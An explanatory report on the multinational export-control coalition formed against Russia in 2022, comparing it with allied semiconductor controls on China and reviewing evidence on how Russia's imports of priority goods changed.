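# The Global Export Control Coalition against Russia, compared with allied chip controls on China

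## How export controls work and why one country's rules are not enough

The Global Export Control Coalition is a group of 39 governments, including the United States, that committed to closely matching controls on exports to Russia and Belarus after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. An export control requires exporters to get a government licence before sending abroad a listed item, or an item for a listed user or use. The coalition's controls fall mainly on dual-use items, which are products, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, such as a kind of chip used in both washing machines and missiles.

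Most of the partners moved within hours. Casey's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023), a Congressional Research Service report, notes that the White House announced on the day of the invasion that the European Union, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had already communicated plans for parallel controls. Counting each EU member, that made 32 governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces dual-use export controls, later added six more to its official list of partners, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 746*: South Korea in March 2022, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland in April, and Taiwan in February 2023. Washington has wanted similar alignment on chips and chipmaking equipment for China since 7 October 2022, when it restricted those exports on its own. Japan's controls took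 effect in July 2023 and the Netherlands' in September 2023, both narrower than the American ones, and only a handful of governments have been central to the effort. Yet Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan all belong to the Russia coalition, and all four make things that China's chip industry needs. This raises the question of why governments that matched Washington so quickly on Russia have been so much slower on China.

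### Items, users and uses

The three main kinds of export control cover items, users and uses. Item controls apply to listed products. BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each item a code, and exporters look up the code and the destination to learn whether a sale needs a licence. User controls apply to named organisations. The American Entity List names foreign organisations, such as the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. Use controls apply to items that exporters could otherwise sell freely, because of what the buyer will do with them. The classic example is a pump or valve bound for a chemical weapons plant.

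*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes all three kinds of control in the American rules on China. In October 2022 BIS created four new item codes for high-performance chips and related equipment and software, none of which came from an international list. It also introduced a use-based control on advanced chip production in China. At the time, "advanced" meant processors made at 16 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, and storage chips with 128 or more layers. BIS has since changed the definition. A further rule restricts people, requiring American citizens and companies to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when everything they work on comes from another country.

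The kinds of export control overlap because each can be evaded when used alone. According to CSIS, the United States for years blocked sales of its best chips to customers with open ties to the Chinese military, but Chinese commercial firms could buy the same chips. Shell companies bought them and passed them on. The October 2022 rules addressed this by covering the whole country, so BIS no longer had to identify which Chinese buyers were fronts.

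### Licences and the officials who grant them

Exports that require a licence can still go ahead if officials approve the application. Officials may treat applications very differently under rules that look alike on paper. They routinely refuse applications under a policy of denial, apart from stated exceptions. They will probably refuse under a presumption of denial, but the applicant can try to persuade them otherwise. Case-by-case review leaves the outcome open.

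For Russia, BIS applies a policy of denial to license applications under its main technology controls. It reviews some applications case by case, on grounds that include flight safety, maritime safety and humanitarian needs, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. For China, the treatment depends on the item. BIS generally approves items covered by its national-security controls when they go to civilian users for civilian purposes, but presumes denial for items that would contribute materially to China's military. Advanced AI chips faced much stricter treatment until January 2026. That month, BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips from a policy of denial to conditional case-by-case review, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *BIS Revises Review Policy for H200 AI Chip Exports* (2026).

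Other governments have the same latitude in licensing. Japan listed 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023, but Reuters, cited by CSIS, reported at the time that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial. Two governments can therefore list the same machine and reach opposite decisions on the same sale. Any count of matching controls based only on the lists will overstate how closely they match.

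In the United States, BIS handles dual-use licences and reviews them with the Defense, State and Energy Departments. The State Department separately licenses weapons, and the Treasury runs financial sanctions. BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a permanent statute that gives the executive wide discretion over what to control and for whom.

The European Union has a dual-use regulation with a common control list, but national authorities grant the licences. CSIS points out that the Union cannot oblige its members to control chip technology outside the agreed lists. Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state control such technology alone for reasons of public security, as the Dutch government did for chipmaking equipment in 2023. European governments have no equivalent of the Entity List, so they have to use sanctions law to block exports to a particular foreign company.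 In Japan, the economy ministry grants licences under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949.

### American rules for goods made abroad

A control on exports from the United States does not cover a machine shipped from a factory in Japan. The United States has two rules for such goods, and no ally has a real equivalent of the more powerful one.

The de minimis rule applies American export controls to foreign-made goods according to their share of controlled American content. Suppose a Japanese firm sells a machine for $10 million, and the machine contains $3 million of American parts. Under BIS's instructions, only parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination count. If those parts are worth $2 million, they make up 20 per cent of the price. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* gives a threshold of 25 per cent for most countries, including China,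 so this rule would not cover a sale there. The threshold for Iran and a few other embargoed countries is 10 per cent, so the same machine sold to one of them would fall under American jurisdiction. BIS has also set the threshold at zero for certain chipmaking equipment, so a single listed American chip inside the machine can be enough to bring it under American jurisdiction. A foreign manufacturer whose product is near the threshold therefore has a reason to buy parts from outside the United States.

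The foreign direct product rule covers goods based on how they were made, regardless of what they contain. Suppose Huawei designs a phone chip and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The finished chip contains no American parts, so the de minimis count is zero. But the foundry prints and etches it with American machines. If those machines come from listed American technology and are essential to production, the chip is their "direct product". If the foundry also knows that Huawei is a party to the deal, it needs a licence from BIS. According to BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, a set of official questions and answers, the rule covers unfinished wafers (the discs of silicon from which chips are cut) as well as finished ones. BIS reviews applications for telecoms gear below the 5G level case by case and presumes denial for the rest.

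Every version of the rule has this two-part test, which covers the product and its destination or recipient. BIS wrote the Huawei version in 2020, after the company had avoided an earlier ban by ordering chips from foreign foundries. It wrote a version for all of Russia in February 2022. Casey observes that the rule lets Washington restrict manufacturers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan without waiting for their governments to act, because virtually every maker of advanced chips uses some American technology.

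Japan had no such rule in July 2019, when it began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals. Japanese firms moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. This was legal and defeated much of the purpose of the controls.

Allied governments have mixed views of the American rule. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told an interviewer in 2022 that some allies "bristle" at American law governing their companies. Others, Wolf said, are privately glad of it, because they share the concern but lack the legal power or political support to act. Casey adds that the rule can shield a partner from retaliation, since its government can deny any part in the decision. But a foreign government that has not agreed to the rule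 has no duty to help enforce it.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the established forum for agreeing on common control lists, and it covers conventional arms and dual-use items. It began work in 1996 with 33 members and now has 42, according to the World Trade Organization. Russia is a member, but China and Taiwan are not.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, the *Initial Elements* (1996), requires members to take all decisions by consensus, so one objection is enough to keep an item off the control list. It also states that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", which rules out a control aimed at China or Russia by name. Each member makes its own licensing decisions. If one member refuses a sale, another may still approve an essentially identical one, but if it does so within three years, it must tell the other members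 within 60 days.

The process is slow even when members cooperate. They normally add items only once a year, and CSIS estimates that a new entry can take up to three years. After the invasion, in 2022 and 2023, Russia's delegation objected to proposals that covered, among other things, equipment for making advanced chips. Several governments then added the same items to their national lists. Officials sometimes call this practice "Wassenaar minus one". It is a form of plurilateral control, which means a control that a chosen group of countries agrees on outside the consensus bodies.

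The Western committee CoCom is an older precedent for a chosen group. It coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. It never had more than 17 members, and each could veto certain sensitive exports by the others.

### The chip supply chain and backfill

Plurilateral control is attractive for chips because relatively few countries supply the inputs that are hardest to make. Engineers design a chip with specialised software. A foundry or memory maker then builds the circuit on a wafer, layer by layer, using lithography machines to print the patterns and other machines to deposit material, etch it away and inspect the result. CSIS cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its buyer.

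American firms lead in chip design and design software, and they make much of the chipmaking equipment. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet light. ASML and Nikon of Japan both make the previous generation, immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print fine patterns through a layer of water. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, competes directly with the big American toolmakers.

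| Product | Main suppliers outside China | Effect if only American firms stop selling |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip designs | Nvidia, AMD (US) | Few foreign substitutes outside China |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens (Germany, with its chip software business based in the US) | Few foreign substitutes |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | None, as there is no American seller |
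| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon (Japan) | None, as there is no American seller |
| Etching and deposition machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Tokyo Electron can take many of the orders |
| Memory chips | Samsung, SK Hynix (South Korea); Micron (US) | Korean firms can take the orders |
| Foundry production | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | Small, as the leading foundries are foreign |

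The etching and memory rows show backfill, where firms in one country replace sales that another country has banned. If the US government stops the American firm Lam Research from selling an etching machine to a Chinese factory and Tokyo Electron sells it a similar one instead, the factory keeps operating and Lam loses the revenue. US officials saw this problem from the start. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea".

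Industry worries most about lost revenue. In a comment on the October 2022 rules that Casey quotes, the trade association SEMI pointed out that three of the five largest equipment companies were American, and warned that they could lose their lead if foreign rivals kept earning the Chinese revenue that pays for research. The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence on how large such losses are. Casey found few empirical studies of what export controls cost the economy as a whole, and an earlier survey by the Congressional Research Service put the direct losses between 0.007 and 0.2 per cent of US output. Even a small loss for the whole economy could include a heavy loss for one industry.

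A unilateral control can still have some effect despite backfill. With fewer sellers, the buyer may pay more or wait longer, so Casey calls such controls less effective rather than ineffective. Over time, the buyer or a third country may build its own industry. The US Defense Department concluded in 2007 that strict American controls had encouraged other countries, many of them allies, to develop competing space industries, though some analysts dispute that finding.

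Backfill also requires a rival producer, and only one or two companies make the most advanced machines. The Dutch government can cut off the world supply of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines by refusing to license ASML's exports, which gives the Netherlands more influence in this field than its size would suggest. Diversion, in which a trader legally buys controlled goods in one country and ships them to a forbidden buyer, can happen even when there is only one producer. It is a much greater danger with ordinary chips, which distributors sell by the million, than with a lithography machine the size of a bus that needs its maker's engineers to keep it running.

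## The February 2022 rule and the partners who matched it

The partners could announce matching controls within hours of the invasion because their officials had spent about a month working out the details with Washington. The Biden administration planned to restrict sales to Russia of goods made anywhere with American technology. It offered to exempt any government that wrote similar controls into its own law, and 32 governments accepted before the first Russian columns reached Kyiv.

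### Preparation before the invasion

Western governments threatened Russia with sanctions before they had agreed on what to ban. EU leaders warned Russia in December 2021. On 24 January 2022, EU ministers repeated that further aggression "would have massive consequences and severe costs", according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/328* (2022). That month, an EU diplomat told a reporter that the possible penalties included an export ban, Fox Business' *'Do the right thing'* later reported.

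The detailed talks began in late January. By 24 February the Commerce Department had held more than 50 discussions with other governments, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Casts a Global Net to Stop Shipments to Russia* (2022). Matthew Borman, who had worked at the department for three decades, did much of the work and spoke to the European Commission and other governments almost every day.

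The Americans and Europeans already had a place to hold these talks, a working group on export controls that they had set up in September 2021 under the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. Kendler (2022), then the assistant secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, recalled in *Keynote Remarks Of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* what companies had told the two sides at a joint event in October 2021. The companies preferred controls that many countries shared, and they wanted American and European policy to line up. They also complained that the reach of American law into Europe discouraged European firms from working with American ones.

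In February Kendler and colleagues from the Treasury travelled to London, Brussels, Paris and Berlin. Borman and a senior aerospace engineer spent the following week in Brussels, going through spreadsheets of technical descriptions with European trade officials from early morning until late at night. The Commission had to consult its 27 member states, above all Germany, France, the Netherlands and Finland, whose companies had the most advanced technology to sell. American officials negotiated remotely with Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

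Some meetings ran for six hours. The Europeans hesitated over several bans Washington wanted, because their companies stood to lose several billion dollars a year in sales to Russia. When talks stalled, the American negotiators put Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, on the phone. According to Fox Business, Raimondo told her counterparts they would not "want to be a holdout" once the body bags started coming out of Ukraine.

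The New York Times describes disputes over three kinds of goods:

- **Nuclear parts.** As Russia's neighbours, the Europeans wanted its reactors to keep receiving safety components, for fear of another Chernobyl. The EU's final rule lets national authorities license exports for the operation, maintenance and safety of civil nuclear plants.
- **Oil.** Officials debated whether to target the Russian oil industry while energy prices and inflation were rising. The EU did ban exports of oil-refining equipment, but its export rules left purchases of Russian oil and gas alone.
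- **Cars.** At least one government insisted that car exports continue. The official who described the dispute did not name it. Japan's ban, when it came in March, left out cars and construction machinery, which made up most of Japanese exports to Russia, according to Air Freight News' *Japan reveals details of chip, machine-tool ban on Russia*.

The talks reached a breakthrough when the Americans offered to exempt countries that adopted their own controls from the new foreign direct product rules.

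### What the American rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) filed its rule for publication on 24 February, and the rule took effect the same day. It created three new licence requirements for Russia. One applied to goods already under American jurisdiction, such as products shipped from the United States. The other two applied to goods made abroad.

**Listed items.** BIS divides the Commerce Control List into ten categories, numbered 0 to 9. The rule required a licence to send Russia any item listed in categories 3 to 9, which cover electronics, computers, telecommunications and information-security equipment, sensors and lasers, navigation equipment, marine equipment, and aerospace and propulsion. BIS extended the requirement beyond these categories in April, as The National Law Review reported.

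Many of the items, such as parts for civil aircraft, were fairly ordinary, and exporters had not previously needed a licence to send them to Russia. BIS included them because Russia could not make many of them itself and needed them to keep aircraft, ships and electronics working. Kendler counted 52 control codes for such items, which the United States had until then controlled on its own for what the regulations call anti-terrorism reasons. The more sensitive items on the international lists were already hard to export to Russia. Washington had applied a presumption of denial to most of these items after Russia used chemical weapons to poison its own nationals, and now adopted a policy of denial instead.

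Officials could consider exceptions to the policy of denial case by case for sales that concerned safety or humanitarian needs, supported civil telecommunications or space cooperation between governments, or went to Russian subsidiaries of companies from the United States or certain friendly countries. They then had to judge whether the sale would benefit the Russian government or defence sector. A few goods needed no licence, including phones and computers for most private individuals and equipment that journalists brought in temporarily.

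**Foreign-made goods for anyone in Russia.** The second requirement came from a new foreign direct product rule covering the whole country. It applied to a product made abroad that met two conditions. First, the product had to be made directly from American technology or software listed in categories 3 to 9, or in a plant whose main equipment came from such technology. Second, the seller had to know that the product was going to Russia, or into a part or piece of equipment made in Russia or destined for it. The second condition also covered production in stages. If a firm sent an unfinished chip to another country for packaging and knew that it would end up in Russia, even the first shipment needed a licence.

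This rule left out goods with no code of their own on the control list, which include most everyday products. Even so, BIS expected it to generate 2,000 licence applications a year, compared with 350 for the requirement on listed items. Those figures suggest that much of the trade Washington wanted to stop lay outside its ordinary jurisdiction.

**Foreign-made goods for the Russian military.** The third requirement was stricter and applied to 49 organisations that BIS classed as military end users, including the defence ministry, the security service FSB and the aircraft makers Sukhoi and Tupolev. BIS moved 45 of them to the Entity List from a narrower list of military buyers, added two more, and tightened the terms for two already there. For these buyers, the rule covered products made with listed American technology from any of the ten categories, including goods with no code of their own.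 It exempted food and medicine, and some common encryption products for the few buyers outside the Russian state. Officials were to refuse every licence application. The New York Times wrote that such organisations could not import "so much as a pencil or toothbrush", although the rule did not cover a foreign pencil made without listed American technology.

BIS gave companies outside the United States more time to adjust. Goods leaving the United States could continue to Russia without a licence only if they were already on a ship or other carrier on 24 February. For goods covered by the two foreign direct product rules, the date was 26 March.

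### The exclusion list

BIS applied the exemption through a list of partners called the exclusion list. To get on it, a government had to commit to "substantially similar" export controls on Russia under its own law. Exports from a listed country then needed no American licence under either of the two new foreign direct product rules.

Listed countries also got relief from the de minimis rule. When a company in a listed country calculates the share of controlled American content in goods it is selling to Russia, it can leave out American parts that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. BIS reserved the right to limit a country's exclusion to certain items, but it gave all of the first 32 countries full exclusions.

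The exclusion depends on where a shipment starts, not on the company's nationality. Suppose a manufacturer makes the same microcontroller, a simple chip of the kind found in washing machines, in Germany and Malaysia. The chip has a code in category 3, and the United States controls it only for anti-terrorism reasons. Both factories use production equipment derived from listed American technology. A distributor in Moscow orders 1,000 chips from each.

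Malaysia is not on the exclusion list. The chips meet the first test because of the equipment used to make them, and the second because the manufacturer knows they are going to Russia. The manufacturer therefore needs a licence from BIS, even if Malaysian law allows the sale. BIS will almost certainly refuse.

Germany is on the list, so the manufacturer does not need an American licence for its German chips. But EU law now bans the sale, because the EU copied the American list's entry for this kind of chip. The German authorities could approve the sale only on a few narrow grounds. The distributor gets no chips in either case, but a different law blocks the sale. If the manufacturer ships the German chips anyway, it can be prosecuted in Germany. Sending them through Malaysia would not avoid the ban, since the EU rule also covers indirect sales to Russia.

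The exclusion does not apply to American goods. If the German warehouse also stocks chips made in Texas, sending them to Moscow requires a licence from BIS as well as permission under EU law.

Now suppose the manufacturer sells a $10,000 measuring instrument with $3,000 of American parts controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. Those parts count in Malaysia but not in Germany. In Malaysia, the instrument falls under American jurisdiction because the parts make up 30 per cent of its price, above the usual 25 per cent threshold.

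Washington gave up little through the exclusion if the partner kept its promise. The U.S. Commerce Department's *Commerce Announces Addition of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, and Switzerland* argues that the partners' domestic controls duplicate the effects of the American rules, so applying both would add little. Partners also had their own police, customs officers and courts to enforce the controls, which mattered because the Commerce Department had only 130 enforcement agents in the United States and nine employees abroad, according to The New York Times.

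### Listing on the strength of a promise

The first version of the list named the original 32 partners. BIS added South Korea, effective 4 March 2022, and Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland on 8 April. It added Taiwan in February 2023, bringing the total to 38. Singapore indicated in March 2022 that it would support the controls, but BIS has not listed it. Belarus became a second target in early March 2022 because Russia had launched part of the invasion from there, and the list now covers the controls on both countries.

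BIS listed the first partners before all of them had changed their laws, and its rule acknowledged that some had committed to similar controls but had "not yet implemented them". On the day of the invasion, the U.S. Commerce Department's *Commerce Implements Sweeping Restrictions on Exports to Russia* described them only as having "announced plans". Washington was relying on its partners' promises, and three of the largest partners carried theirs out at different speeds.

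| | Listed by BIS | Own controls in force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 24 February | 26 February | 2 days |
| United Kingdom | 24 February | 1 March | 5 days |
| Japan, items on international lists | 24 February | 5 March | 9 days |
| Japan, other technology | 24 February | 18 March | 22 days |

In *America's Hidden Tool is Hobbling Russia's War Machine with Multilateral Impact*, Don Graves (2023), then deputy commerce secretary, wrote that the partners had released their rules "essentially in lockstep" after months of joint work. He had helped lead the policy, but the EU and UK dates support his account. Japan took three weeks to complete its controls. The delay did not create a large gap between Japanese exporters and those in unlisted countries, because BIS had given goods under its foreign direct product rules a grace period until 26 March.

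### What the partners' rules covered

**European Union.** The EU had banned exports of dual-use items to the Russian military since 2014. Its regulation of 25 February extended the ban to civilian buyers. It also banned the goods listed in Annex VII, which are electronics, computers, telecommunications, sensors, lasers and marine equipment below the thresholds of the international control lists. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), a guide for exporters, confirms that the EU selected these items together with its partners. According to Kendler, the partners had adopted the American list of 52 codes. The EU separately banned exports of oil-refining equipment and of aviation and space goods, and banned insurance and repairs for the aviation and space goods.

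The EU created its own counterpart to the exclusion list. Its regulation defines a "partner country" as one with "substantially equivalent" export controls, and at first it named only the United States. European authorities may license some civilian sales to the Russian subsidiaries of companies from partner countries, as they may for subsidiaries of European companies. The regulation also provides for sharing information with partners. The benefits are modest because the EU had no foreign direct product rule to exempt partners from.

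**United Kingdom.** Britain's *Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) (Amendment) (No. 3) Regulations 2022* (2022) followed the same plan. They banned dual-use exports to Russia whoever the buyer was (UK Government, 2022) and added a list of "critical-industry" goods and technology. The law firm Covington, in *U.S., UK, and EU Impose Additional Sanctions and Export Controls* (2022), found the British list similar in scope to Annex VII. British restrictions on related services, such as technical assistance, also apply to British nationals working abroad, so a British engineer could break them by repairing a controlled machine in Moscow.

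**Japan.** The Japanese cabinet approved its first ban on 26 February and expanded the measures three times by 8 March, according to Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu's *Japan's Economic Sanctions against Russia* (2022). The first step covered items on the international control lists, including some machine tools, and took effect on 5 March, according to Seisanzai Japan (2022). The fuller ban of 18 March covered 266 products and 26 technologies. These included semiconductors, communication equipment and design programs for chipmaking machines, according to The Japan Times (2022), which also reports a ban on exports of oil-refining equipment. Japan also barred exports to certain Russian organisations, including the defence ministry and an aircraft manufacturer, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan introduces further sanctions against Russia and Belarus*.

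These rules were similar but not identical to the American ones. The EU's differed in at least three ways that affected what a company could sell.

The American and EU rules treated Russian military buyers differently. The American rules stopped almost everything under American jurisdiction from reaching the 49 listed organisations. The EU kept its own list of organisations linked to Russia's defence industry, but its export ban applied only to dual-use items and those in Annex VII. A German factory could therefore sell an ordinary spare part to a listed Russian shipyard, unless financial sanctions or another rule prevented it. The American rule for military end users might have covered that part if the factory had used listed American technology, but because of the exclusion, the rule did not apply to exports from Germany. Kendler acknowledged that partners had handled this element "in different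 ways", some with lists of their own and others through financial sanctions.

The American and EU rules also treated existing contracts differently. The American rule let goods in transit arrive but made no general allowance for contracts that companies had already signed. The EU had no special provision for goods in transit, but exporters could apply until 1 May to complete contracts from before 26 February. National authorities could approve these applications case by case, including some for buyers on the EU's defence-industry list. For a few months, a European company with an old contract might therefore be able to make a sale that was closed to an American competitor.

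The EU and the United States also treated components differently. Under the European Commission's guidance, an uncontrolled product remains uncontrolled even if it contains a part listed in Annex VII, provided that the sale is not a way around the rules. The American de minimis rule can cover such a product because of its parts. The United States agreed not to apply its rules to certain products of this kind from the EU, even when an Annex VII part was their main element, as long as national authorities made the required checks on the buyer and the use.

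These differences show how BIS applied "substantially similar." It accepted partners that covered the same technology and refused most civilian sales, without requiring the same legal text or exceptions. That made it easier for governments with very different laws to join, but it left some gaps between their controls.

### Why the partners agreed

Borman told The New York Times that allies had long worried about the extraterritorial reach of American controls, and that exempting countries with their own rules "was really the key piece". His explanation fits the talks, in which the offer of an exclusion produced the breakthrough. It also fits the complaints European companies had made in October 2021, which Kendler said the department had in mind when it designed the exclusion.

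A government that joined the coalition kept control over its own companies' exports. If it stayed out, Washington would regulate many of those exports anyway. Many of the sales would be blocked either way, so refusing to join would have saved the government's exporters less business than it might seem.

But the exclusion cannot fully explain why governments joined, because the same terms were open to others that did not take them. Turkey, a NATO member in a customs union with the EU, is not on the list, and the Commission's guidance treats it like any other country without matching sanctions. Companies in Turkey had to comply with the American foreign direct product rules, but the prospect of being excluded from them did not persuade the government to join. Borman had also negotiated the deal he was describing. His account is better evidence of how willing governments settled their differences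 over American jurisdiction than of why they were willing.

Raimondo gave a different reason, the threat of an imminent attack. "We all got religion fast," she said in March 2022, according to Fox Business. The EU diplomat's account from January supports her explanation, since it shows that Europeans were considering an export ban before the most intense weeks of negotiation. The freeze on the Russian central bank's assets also supports it. Washington did not raise the idea before the invasion because it feared that Russia would move the money. When Washington did raise it, with images of the bombing on television, the Europeans agreed almost at once, even though the freeze came with no exemption from American export rules.

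Earlier cooperation helped as well. The EU had kept sanctions on Russia since 2014, and its working group with Washington was already five months old when Russia invaded. Mark Gitenstein, the American ambassador to the EU, credited Borman with assembling the coalition "from scratch" in a profile by Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US government employees. That is true in the sense that the coalition was new in 2022 as a group with a common list.

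Finally, the negotiators made joining less burdensome by allowing exceptions for nuclear safety and existing contracts in Europe, and by letting Japan keep exporting the cars and construction machinery that made up most of its sales to Russia. The partners still gave up business, and most of the trade at stake was theirs. Kendler estimated that about 5 per cent of Russia's imports came from the United States, compared with roughly 50 per cent from the coalition as a whole.

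## What Russia could still buy after the controls

The coalition's controls almost ended direct shipments of war-related technology from member countries to Russia. But Russia kept buying many of the same companies' products, mostly through China and Hong Kong and often at much higher prices. Estimates of the drop in its total imports of these goods range from a tenth to more than half, largely because researchers used different customs data and baselines.

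### The common high priority list

Most of the estimates rely on the common high priority list, which the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan drew up to identify the goods Russia most wants for its weapons. BIS published 38 entries in July 2023 and added seven in September, after the four partners met in Washington, according to BIS's *Commerce, International Partners Continue Coordination in Response to Russia's Illegal Invasion* (2023). The partners added machine tools in February 2024, and the list now has 50 entries.

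Each entry on the priority list is a six-digit code from the Harmonized System, which customs services worldwide use to classify goods. A freight company in Turkey may not know a chip's code on the American control list, but it will find the customs code on the shipping papers. If that code is on the priority list and the buyer is a new trading firm with no obvious use for chips, the company has reason to ask questions before accepting the order.

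The list ranks goods in tiers. Tier 1 contains the chips that matter most for precision-guided weapons. Russia cannot make these chips, and few other countries produce them. Russia may be able to make some of the goods in tier 2, while those in tier 3 have a wider range of foreign suppliers.

| Tier | Goods |
|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits |
| 2 | Wireless communications, satellite navigation and passive electronic components |
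| 3.A | Discrete electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras |
| 3.B | Bearings, optical components and other mechanical parts |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts |

The four partners met regularly to keep their controls aligned. After Washington, they met in Tokyo in February 2024 (BIS, *Russia Export Controls Communique*, 2024) and in Brussels that July (BIS, *Statement on export controls and restrictions against Russia*, 2024). The G7 countries and the EU also set up a group on export control enforcement in September 2023, where officials exchange information about evasion and compare methods. A year later, the group published its first joint guidance for companies (BIS, *G7 Announces Industry Guidance on Preventing Evasion of Export Controls and Sanctions*, 2024).

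The list works only if companies check it, and some can't easily do so. Experts interviewed for *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025), an evaluation by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, pointed out that banks see payments rather than goods, and that manufacturers have no duty to know everyone who buys their products after the first sale.

### How far imports fell

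*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024), from the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics, used records of individual shipments into Russia to measure imports under the 45 codes then on the priority list. Russia imported an average of $1.04 billion of these goods a month between January 2021 and February 2022. The average fell to $565 million in March to July 2022, then returned to $1.04 billion for the rest of the year. In the first ten months of 2023 it was $932 million, 10 per cent below its level before March 2022.

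Even that 10 per cent may overstate the lasting fall, because Russia stocked up before the invasion, importing $1.59 billion a month in the last quarter of 2021. Without those three months, the baseline would be about $0.89 billion a month, slightly less than Russia imported a month in 2023. The controls had a clearer effect on a wider set of goods, covered by 485 more detailed codes, that the researchers considered critical to military industry. Monthly imports of those goods were still 28.8 per cent below the original baseline in 2023.

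Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, also used Russian customs records, but they tried to separate the effect of the bans from other effects of the war. They matched the records with the export bans of 35 countries, which covered about 6,000 ten-digit product codes. They then compared trade in banned and permitted products before and after the invasion (difference-in-differences). If imports of a banned German pump fall by more than imports of a permitted German product, they attribute the extra fall to the ban.

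They found that Russia's imports of sanctioned products from the countries that had banned them fell by 55 per cent relative to other trade, and that the drop reached nearly 72 per cent by December 2023. Imports of these products from friendlier countries such as China and Turkey rose by almost 150 per cent. Counting all sources, imports of sanctioned products fell by 27 per cent, so new routes and suppliers made up for about half of the direct loss. These figures are averages for a very wide range of goods, and Russia may have worked harder to replace the chips and parts on the priority list.

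GAO added up what 51 countries and Hong Kong reported exporting to Russia under the 50 priority codes. Adjusted for inflation, the total fell from $12.2 billion in 2021 to $7.3 billion in 2022, then rose to $8.2 billion in 2023. The increase came from tiers 3 and 4, while exports in tiers 1 and 2, which Washington considers the most important, fell again.

The KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) extended this kind of analysis into 2025 and found that the value of imports had been down by more than half for a long period.

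| Study | Customs data | Goods | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilousova and colleagues | Russian | 45 priority codes | January–October 2023 with January 2021–February 2022 | −10% |
| Egorov and colleagues | Russian | Sanctioned products among about 6,000 codes | Sanctioned with other products, through 2023 | −27% |
| GAO | Exporting countries' | 50 priority codes | 2023 with 2021, after inflation | −33% |
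| Risinger and colleagues | Exporting countries' | 50 priority codes | Wartime with pre-invasion level | More than −50% |

Exporting countries' figures probably exaggerate the fall. Traders and governments that fear sanctions have a reason to hide sales to Russia, and the United Arab Emirates publishes no usable figures. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method undercounts the trade and that China and Hong Kong are two important sources of the discrepancy. But complete Russian records are available only through 2023, so those records cannot show whether imports fell further as enforcement tightened.

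Chinese data suggest that reported trade remained low. China exported $1.9 billion of priority goods to Russia in the first half of 2025, according to *Despite falling oil and car shipments dragging down headline trade figures*, an analysis by the Stockholm research centre SCEEUS. If that was about three-quarters of the total, as the KSE Institute estimates, Russia was importing roughly $5 billion a year through reported trade, about two-fifths of GAO's figure for 2021.

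### Goods from coalition companies

A chip can come from an American company without passing through the United States. For example, a Texas company might design a chip and have it made in Malaysia, and a Hong Kong distributor might then sell it to a Russian buyer and ship it from mainland China. Bilousova and colleagues traced each of these stages for priority goods in the first ten months of 2023. Their definition of the coalition differs slightly from BIS's, mainly because it includes Singapore.

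| Share of Russia's priority imports | Coalition | China | Hong Kong | Turkey | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By headquarters of the producer | 43.9% | 41.0% | – | – | – |
| By place of manufacture | 20.9% | 63.1% | – | – | – |
| By location of the final seller | 9.7% | 38.0% | 30.9% | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| By place of final shipment | 4.8% | 53.2% | 22.7% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

Coalition companies produced at least 43.9 per cent of the goods, and American companies alone produced 25.5 per cent. Not all of the sales were illegal, because the controls allow exemptions and licences. But less than 5 per cent of the goods left from coalition territory, so customs officers there could do little about much of the trade.

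More than a quarter of Russia's priority imports were made for coalition companies in factories outside the coalition, and about two-thirds of those goods came from China. Bilousova and colleagues recommended that America's coalition partners adopt their own versions of the US foreign direct product rule to cover such goods.

Parts from Russian weapons also show how much Russia depended on coalition companies. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had catalogued 2,797 foreign components by the time of the study. Coalition companies made 95 per cent of them, and Chinese companies 4 per cent. Russia may have bought some of these parts before 2022, so the count does not measure recent trade, but it suggests that Russian weapons makers had not found many substitutes.

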